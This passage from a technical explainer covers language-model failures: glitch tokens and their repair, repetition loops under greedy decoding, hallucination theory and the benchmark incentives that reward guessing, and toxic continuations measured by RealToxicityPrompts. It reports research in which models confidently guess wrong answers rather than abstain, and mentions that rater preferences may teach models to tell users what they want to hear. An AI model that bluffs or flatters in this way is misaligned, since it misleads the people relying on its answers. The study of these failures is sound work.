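Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident while looking at how token vectors cluster. They then asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed on a few thousand. ChatGPT could repeat most of those but failed on 374, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. The researchers classed 133 of the 374 as truly weird. The other 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

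In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched 24 models systematically for under-trained tokens, using the tokens' vectors as evidence. Most vocabularies contain a few entries that cannot have appeared in training, such as spare slots, so a token with a similar vector probably had little training either. In models that keep separate vectors for reading and writing tokens, an unusually short reading vector is another sign. Land and Bartolo took the 2% of each vocabulary that looked most likely to be under-trained and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

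Their method needs access to the model's parameters, but not to the training text, which outsiders can't inspect. If a token's vector barely changed during training, that is good evidence that the string rarely appeared in the text. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's behaviour, searching for tokens that make its next-token predictions most uncertain.

Current models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and classed between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. These figures don't show that the problem has grown more than tenfold since 2024, because a token counted if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Models read tokens rather than letters, so they can miscount the letters even in a token that appeared often in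 training. Models failed to repeat 7% to 10% of tokens, which is still far more than Land and Bartolo found, but the test required an exact match, so turning "ysics" into "physics" would count as a failure. The lower figures are a better guide to how many tokens lack training, and the higher ones to how many can cause trouble when a product needs exact text.

These errors can be hard to notice. When a user asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, the model described a game about building forts. When the string had a space in the middle, the model correctly described a library of icons for websites. Five models, each tested on a sample of 2,000 glitch tokens, averaged 45% accuracy across three tasks: answering questions about the string, copying it, and completing code that contained it.

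The evidence on closed models is more anecdotal. When asked in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people". Tang and colleagues also cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), which found that Claude Opus 5 gave long, unrelated answers to the message "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else. All the words in that message are common, and Hruss suspects instead that Claude was acting like a base model and continuing an unfinished prompt. If so, the message was unfamiliar only relative to the post-training data, where people presumably tend to attach the thing they refer to.

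### Removing glitch tokens

Providers could avoid most glitch tokens by building the tokenizer from the text they will train on, then checking the trained model for token vectors that barely changed during training. Changing the vocabulary afterwards is awkward because the model's parameters depend on it. OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by February 14, 2023, although GPT-3 still responded abnormally to the same strings.

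One repair is to delete the merge that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer splits the string into smaller, familiar pieces, but this can create new glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.8 and fixed 41% of its glitch tokens, but the total rose from 11.9% of the vocabulary to 12.7%. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure", and the model failed on the pieces.

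Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces a glitch token only where it appears in the final input. For each one, a program tries different ways of spelling the same string with healthy tokens and keeps the one that works best. They compared it with three methods that intervene inside the model:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed (average of ten models) | Normal tokens broken (all ten models) |
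|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | the network's internal values as it runs | 24.6% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | the token's vector, which it blends with those of normal tokens | 58.4% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | a small trained module added to the network | 70.7% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | the tokens the model receives | 85.1% | 0 |

The zero follows from the design, because GlitchPatch never alters a normal token. There is more reason to doubt the ranking, since Tang and colleagues were testing their own method. Fan, Li and Li (2026) report in *GlitchCleaner* that their method repaired an average of 86.9% of glitch tokens in their tests. Both results suggest that most glitch tokens can be repaired without retraining the model. Some cannot, including the 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens that are so short that no other tokens can spell them.

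Developers who use a closed model usually send it text, not token numbers, so they depend on the provider for such a repair. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an earlier paper by the GlitchPatch team, says the team reported glitch tokens to nine affected providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Loops on ordinary inputs

Models also write useless text when every token in the input is familiar. The repetition and stray sentences that OpenAI's 2022 model card warned about can occur without any unusual strings in the input. One cause is how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reported that 43% of the short word sequences in greedy output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing.

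Choosing the most likely token every time can produce unlikely text, such as a repeating loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains this with small networks trained to find a path through a star-shaped map. Five branches lead away from the centre, and only one reaches the goal. In the training examples, a walker at the centre took the right branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. Going back was easy to learn, but the networks struggled to learn which branch was right. A network that can't tell the branches apart does best by dividing the 70% equally, which gives each branch 14% and makes going back, at 30%, the most likely single move. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time it reaches the centre, because the probabilities there are the same on each visit.

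If the easy move has probability p and the model splits the remaining probability evenly among n alternatives, greedy decoding keeps choosing the easy move whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. In a mathematical proof, for example, the easy move is to restate a fact rather than find the next step.

Developers can add randomness with a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and values near zero approach greedy decoding. In the example, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 lowers the chance of going back from 90% to 30%, and the chance of going back ten times in a row from 35% to about one in 170,000. But the network still picks the right branch only 14% of the time, so it leaves the loop without reliably finding the right path.

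Real models behave similarly. Pipis and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would have looped no more often than the original, so the difference suggests errors in learning. Harder problems also caused more loops, 51% compared with 13% for the easiest ones.

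One of the traces shows how drift can come before a loop. The task was to pair twelve letters into six words. The small model counted the pairings correctly, then kept deriving in different ways that each word was a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement endlessly. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text from just before the loop, it made substantial progress. Drift is harder to measure than looping because no exact phrase recurs. The closest measure in the study is answer length. Even at high temperatures, where looping largely disappeared, the small models wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

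*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that each repetition of a sentence in the context made another more likely. Models may learn this from their training data, where a document that has repeated a line five times will probably repeat it again. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitively, and that discouraging attention to repeated words during training reduced this repetition.

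The data can't be the whole cause. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models trained on the same collection of text. He started with random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the model's most likely next token given only the last two. Models of the Pythia family often ended up repeating line breaks forever, while the larger GPT-Neo models reached a line break just as often but then produced other tokens. The effect mostly vanished when models were given the last 16 tokens instead of two, so it is weak evidence about loops in long answers.

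Glitch tokens are a distribution-shift failure, but most loops arise on ordinary requests. They come from gaps in what the model learned and from a decoding rule that always picks the most likely next token, even when it is only slightly more likely than the others. Distribution shift can still contribute to loops, because unfamiliar input can make a model's predictions less certain. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that models, especially small ones, fall back on repetition when their next-token predictions are uncertain.

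Loops had become less common by 2023, as models grew and post-training improved, but reasoning models brought them back. Qwen's documentation tells developers not to use greedy decoding with its Qwen3 models in thinking mode, because it can lead to "endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* similarly advises leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. These warnings are more useful than a general statement about unfamiliar inputs, because each names a setting, the failure it can cause and the remedy. Google's later Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting, according to a July 2026 blog post by Vincent Schmalbach, so developers can no longer cause loops by lowering it.

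Some loops probably have other triggers. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reported endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. Each of these ran until it hit the output limit, even when the limit was 32,000 tokens, and the developer has to pay for those tokens. A short program can catch such a loop by counting repeated phrases, then stop the request and send it again. This check would miss the answer about building forts, which is fluent and never repeats itself. To find failures like that, a developer can ask the model to repeat and explain every product name and code identifier it will handle, and check the answers before release.

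## Inaccurate text and invented facts

The false answer about building forts is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. Most hallucinations don't involve a glitch token. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their colleague Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, none of which is in autumn, when Kalai was born. Hallucinations about the radio host Mark Walters and about publishers in Munich led to court cases.

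*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the birthday example to introduce a two-part explanation. Training a model to predict text leads it to produce false statements even if the text contains no errors, and the tests that companies use afterwards reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

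### Writing statements and judging them

The first part compares writing true statements with an easier task, recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made up of plausible statements, each either valid or an error. Half of the test consists of valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half consists of errors picked at random. A base model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the researchers count a probability above 1/|E| as the answer "valid" and anything lower as "error". They proved that

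error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense, as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The proof covers the two ways the model can fail the test. First, the model may give an error a probability above the threshold. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes this one with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice its share of the test. Second, the model may give valid statements a probability no higher than the threshold. If δ is zero, the model writes statements in this low-probability group as often as they occur in the training text. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so these valid statements make up at most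 |V|/|E| of what the model writes. The rest of the group's share must be errors.

Suppose a text states each of 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a model has learned the form of these statements but none of the dates. It gives each of the 365,000 possible statements the same probability, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels everything an error and gets half the test wrong. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. According to the bound, at least 99.725% of the birthdays the model writes are wrong. The true figure is 364 out of 365, or 99.726%.

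Training tends to keep δ small, where δ is the gap between how often a model writes its high-probability statements and how often they appear in the training text. If the model wrote them too often, lowering all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ and predicts text badly.

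The bound therefore applies to base models. Post-training can move a model's probabilities away from those in the training text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that also hold for new sentences, but they can't predict a person's birthday from such patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to asking an image classifier for a pet's date of birth from its photograph, a task that training on more photographs of other pets would not make easier.

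### Facts that occur only once

Real models can state many birthdays correctly, so Kalai and colleagues used a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how many they can't. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are the only one for that person. If one mention were removed at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't include that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next mention from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the collection.

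A calibrated base model gives a date, rather than "I don't know", about as often as its training text does. If a person's birthday isn't in that text, the model has to guess, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. The share of birthday facts that appear only once in the text indicates how many are missing. If that share is 20%, the model should be wrong on roughly 20% of birthdays or more. Most of these errors concern the missing birthdays.

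The theorem subtracts several corrections from the 20%. With N training examples, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. Even if δ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, and it takes 100 million to guarantee 18%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get by with an error rate close to s, so for large collections the estimate is about right in both directions.

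The result depends on these assumptions:

- The correct answers are random and independent, so no pattern connects one fact with another.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training text contains no errors.
- The questions come from the same distribution as those in training.
- The model is calibrated, so δ is small.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the text contains mistakes, when facts can be written in several ways, or when the questions come from a different distribution. However, assuming that facts are random leads to an overestimate of errors when the facts follow patterns. For example, a person's native language is easier to guess from their name than their birthday is, so a model can be right about the native language of many people it has never read about.

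An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training collection is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, and that avoiding this requires a further assumption about probabilities. The newer theorem does not have this problem because its correction for collection size shrinks as the collection grows.

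Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between hallucination, calibration, and facts that appear only once in the training data. Consistent with this link, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and most capitals appear many times in any large collection of text. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though publications usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The theorem sets a minimum error rate, and other causes can add to it.

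### Ordinary questions with false answers

In the theorem, the questions come from the same distribution as the training text, so none of this involves distribution shift. A question about a stranger's birthday has the same form as thousands of questions that the model can answer, so its wording doesn't reveal that the model lacks that one fact. A developer who heeded OpenAI's 2022 warning and kept to familiar kinds of input could still receive invented birthdays.

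Kalai and colleagues treat distribution shift as one cause among several. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may mislead a model because the training text probably contains few questions like it. Other false statements have different causes:

- The training text contains the error, as with common misconceptions, and the model repeats it.
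- The model is poorly suited to the task. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, partly because it reads tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.
- The answer would take too much computation, as in decrypting a message without the key.

These causes need different remedies. A search tool can supply a missing birthday, but it does nothing for letter counting.

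### Tests that reward guessing

The second part of the argument is about why post-training reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, and it is better to abstain. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

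Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Companies use such scores to choose training data, methods and models.

A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a set of 4,326 short factual questions, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and says that a model should get as many right as possible while getting few wrong. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, its model o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini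 was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues retested both models. They asked each question once without mentioning the scoring, and once with a note that only correct answers earned credit and so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
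| GPT-5-mini | told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction made GPT-5-mini the more accurate of the two. It answered an additional 61.7% of the questions but only an additional 5.8% correctly, so about 9% of the extra guesses were right. That is close to the 10% chance in the example above, and scoring by accuracy rewards such guesses.

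The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives results for questions that didn't mention the scoring. Its wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
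| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a company that judged it by accuracy would reject it. The scoring method can also change how models rank. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were clearly more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus scored slightly higher than both with a one-point penalty for each error.

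Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. When they did this, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty above zero. Scores also improved at zero, but there the researchers had replaced the check with a prompt that chose the better of the two answers. Stating the penalty made the models abstain more, but still far too little. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering.

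A check for agreement also can't catch an error that the model makes both times. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found that methods for detecting hallucinations detect inconsistency rather than falsehood. That would explain why 9% to 20% of the answers were still wrong.

### What models learn to say when they don't know

Unfamiliar questions do matter in fine-tuning, the further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They called an example unfamiliar if it required knowledge the base model lacked. For trivia questions, they measured this by taking 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones.

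During fine-tuning, a model can't reliably produce the right answer to an unfamiliar question, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues expected it to fall back on this "blind guess" on later unfamiliar questions. They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with several sets of examples that differed only in how they treated the unfamiliar questions.

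In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training examples were always B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three models on trivia. The model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as familiarity fell. The third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

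This resembles the earlier finding that networks drift towards a constant prediction on inputs far from their training data. In a fine-tuned language model, the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples determine what the model drifts towards. Kang and colleagues also distinguish questions outside the base model's knowledge, which tend to produce plausible falsehoods, from questions unlike the fine-tuning examples, which tend to produce nonsense.

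Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and to abstain when it lost none. Only the reward for abstaining had changed, which supports the second part of Kalai's argument.

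These experiments used a small model and short answers, and the researchers could measure which facts the model had learned. The result still matters to developers who fine-tune a model on their own material, as Google recommends for specialised uses. If the examples confidently state many facts that the base model hasn't learned, fine-tuning may train it to answer confidently even when it hasn't learned the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

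The models that score answers during reinforcement learning can make the same mistake. When all the unfamiliar examples in such a model's training were true, it generally rated unfamiliar claims as true, which would reward the assistant for inventing them. Kang and colleagues found that training the scoring model not to overrate unfamiliar claims made the assistant's biographies and plot summaries more accurate.

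### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing raises a model's score on most tests, but not that this is why models guess. Proving that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which Kang and colleagues did only on a small scale. Leaderboards also don't force companies to release models that guess, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which left over half of SimpleQA unanswered and lost a little accuracy as a result. A provider chooses its own rewards in post-training and could penalise errors without waiting for public tests to change. The reward for abstaining clearly affects a model's behaviour, but how much of today's guessing comes from public leaderboards is uncertain.

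*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the argument alongside evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their ratings may learn to tell users what they want to hear, and changing how factual tests are scored would not remove that incentive.

Some researchers consider hallucination unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls it mathematically inevitable, partly because of a theorem by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does simple sums, and otherwise says "I don't know". The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, presumably including "I don't know",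 while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. No model can know everything, but a model can abstain instead of making things up. A model that abstains on everything is useless, so the harder problem is getting it to abstain on the right questions.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the models' architecture, which produces coherent text without access to the world it describes, and so would persist even if other causes were removed. This is hard to reconcile with how much error rates differ between models of similar design. Kalai's bound doesn't depend on the architecture.

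Training a model to abstain might make it lose knowledge or become less useful. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested this by training a model with a pass-or-fail reward based on checking its answers against retrieved documents. The trained model made fewer claims in the biographies it wrote, but nearly as many correct ones. When it had to answer every question on a trivia test, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training had not erased its knowledge.

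Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A developer can state one in the model's instructions, but the negative scores suggest that this alone won't make a model cautious enough.

### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test first appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

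Scores have risen quickly since. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a score of 20, with 57% of its answers right, so it was wrong on about 37% of the questions. A later version of the leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 with a score of 43, with 67% right and about 24% wrong. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 67, with 79% right and about 12% wrong.

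Fable 5.2 abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9% or so of the questions. Artificial Analysis separately reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. The rate is about 57% for Fable 5.2, which means it answered wrongly more often than it abstained or answered partially. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the rate is 4%. Argon is therefore wrong on at most 4% of all questions, but its overall score is lower than Fable's, so it must give considerably fewer right answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do in the product.

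A model with little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. On the earlier leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI illustrates this with a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline to answer, while a model with a little has to assess whether that is enough.

### The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews

Many people encounter these errors in AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results. The New York Times asked the AI startup Oumi to test the overviews and published the results in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions as Google searches. The answers were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, when it used Gemini 3. In Google's own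 test, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without web search, so searching the web appears to prevent most of the errors.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on a smaller set of questions that Google had checked. That answers the complaint about mistakes, but SimpleQA's questions are still deliberately difficult, so the error rate on everyday searches could well be lower. The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies the 9% error rate to all of Google's more than five trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an AI Overview and was as hard as a SimpleQA question.

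Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own model to judge whether the linked pages supported them. It checked only a small sample of these judgements by hand. Oumi also sells tools for detecting hallucinations. Its accuracy figures are still plausible, since they fit Google's own results.

The errors in the article show how an answer can be wrong even when the correct facts are available. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him, but said there was no record of his induction. It also gave the wrong year for the opening of the Bob Marley Museum; Wikipedia, one of its sources, contained both the right year and the wrong one. A BBC podcast host published an invented story about winning a hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists, and a day later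 Google repeated it as fact.

Below each overview, Google tells users that AI can make mistakes and that they should double-check. Oumi found that the linked pages didn't fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February, so users who checked the links would often have had to search again to confirm a correct answer. Oumi counted an answer as unsupported if any claim in it lacked support, including details the user hadn't asked for. Only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported.

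## Offensive text that continues the context

Base models are trained on web text, which contains many hostile comments. When the context is an angry comment thread, another angry comment is often the most likely continuation, and a model that predicts one is doing what it was trained to do. This becomes a problem when a product shows that prediction to a user. OpenAI's 2022 warning about inputs unlike the training data doesn't cover this failure, because hostile comments are common in that data.

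### Accurate predictions of unwanted text

Suppose 4% of the documents in a training collection are hostile. Insults appear in 30% of the sentences in those documents and in 0.1% of sentences elsewhere. A sentence picked at random then has a 1.3% chance of containing an insult. But if a sentence contains one, there is a 93% chance that its document is hostile, so the chance of an insult in the next sentence rises to 28%. A model that ignored the first insult and still predicted 1.3% would have an average loss of 1.22, compared with 0.59 for a model that predicted 28%. Training therefore favours the second model.

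*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls the goal of predicting the next token on a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. This mismatch needs a different remedy from distribution shift. If a model fails on cartoons because it was trained only on photographs, engineers can train it on cartoons, but training a base model on more hostile threads would make it better at continuing them. A held-out test of next-token prediction wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that predicts insults accurately gets a good score.

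Distribution shift can still contribute. If hostile threads are rare in the post-training data, the polite behaviour the model learned from that data may not carry over to such threads.

Whether an offensive continuation is a failure also depends on the product. Ouyang and colleagues point out that toxic text could harm a chatbot's users but help an engineer who needs examples to train a toxicity detector. They first asked labelers whether outputs were potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

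### RealToxicityPrompts

The standard test of this behaviour is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from an open copy of the web collection that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. They scored each sentence with the Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic, while the other 77,000 counted as non-toxic.

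Each of five base models then generated 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long. The "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The researchers also counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | At least one toxic in 25, toxic prompts | At least one toxic in 25, non-toxic prompts |
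|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, set to Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

These figures describe the worst of many attempts, so they rise with the number of attempts. With no prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 attempts and 0.65 over 100. A user who sees a single continuation runs a much smaller risk. If every non-toxic prompt were equally risky for GPT-3, a toxicity rate of 2.7% per continuation would produce the 50% in the table, and 7.8% would produce the 87% for toxic prompts. Prompts differ in risk, so the true average rates must be higher, but the table doesn't show by how much.

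The non-toxic prompts were also more likely than ordinary text to come from toxic sentences. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more as a whole, so over a third of the non-toxic prompts must have come from sentences that turned toxic later. Gehman and colleagues noticed that the non-toxic prompts most likely to produce toxic continuations often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of".

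One result seems to contradict the claim that hostile continuations are accurate predictions. In the human-written sentences, a toxic first half did not make a toxic second half more likely (the correlation was −0.08), but the models' continuations became more toxic as the prompts did. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, found the same pattern and took it as a sign that prompts sometimes influence language models too strongly.

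However, the way the researchers chose the sentences can produce a negative correlation by itself. Suppose that in ordinary text 2% of first halves are toxic, and that the second half is toxic 20% of the time after a toxic first half but only 1.6% of the time after a clean one. In a sample chosen so that half the sentences contain something toxic, the second half is still toxic 20% of the time after a toxic first half, but it is now toxic 31% of the time after a clean one, because the sample includes far more toxic sentences than ordinary text does. We therefore can't use the human sentences to judge how closely the models matched ordinary text, or to measure how much a model may exaggerate the pattern.

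Gehman and colleagues also examined GPT-2's training data and classed 4.3% of the documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums. At least 63,000 documents had been shared on forums that Reddit later banned or restricted.

Removing the behaviour from GPT-2 was difficult. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation only from 88% to 81%. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 59%. Steering the model's internal state away from toxicity during generation lowered it to 49%, but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. The researchers also sampled only ten continuations per prompt for this method, which by itself lowers the figure.

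### What a toxicity score measures

All of these results depend on the Perspective API, which is itself a machine-learning component. Google trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. Three of the researchers checked its scores by hand on 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. Their judgements correlated with the scores at 0.83 for the web documents but only 0.65 for GPT-2's texts. The API was probably less reliable on machine-written text because it was trained on comments by people.

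The toxicity detector's errors also fall more heavily on some groups. Gehman and colleagues cite studies in which detectors overrated the toxicity of text in African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". Detectors rely too much on individual words, and some words that are insults in one community are ordinary in another. A provider that used toxicity scores to clean its training data could remove a lot of harmless text by Black authors and end up with a model that works less well for Black users. Ouyang and colleagues cite evidence that efforts to make models less toxic have had this kind of side effect.

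Quoted speech poses a similar problem, since a court report and a threatening message can contain the same words. Gehman and colleagues did not measure errors on quotations, but one of their examples of a toxic document, with a score of 0.84, shows this problem. Its writer appears to voice crude insults against Melania Trump to accuse political opponents of misogyny. The passage is hostile either way, but readers can't tell from the score whose view the insults express. This is also unclear for the prompts that end inside an open quotation, where a model may be writing an unpleasant character's lines.

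A scorer that relies on offensive words can also miss hostile text that contains none, such as an insinuation Grok made in 2025 about somebody's Jewish surname.

### InstructGPT with and without instructions

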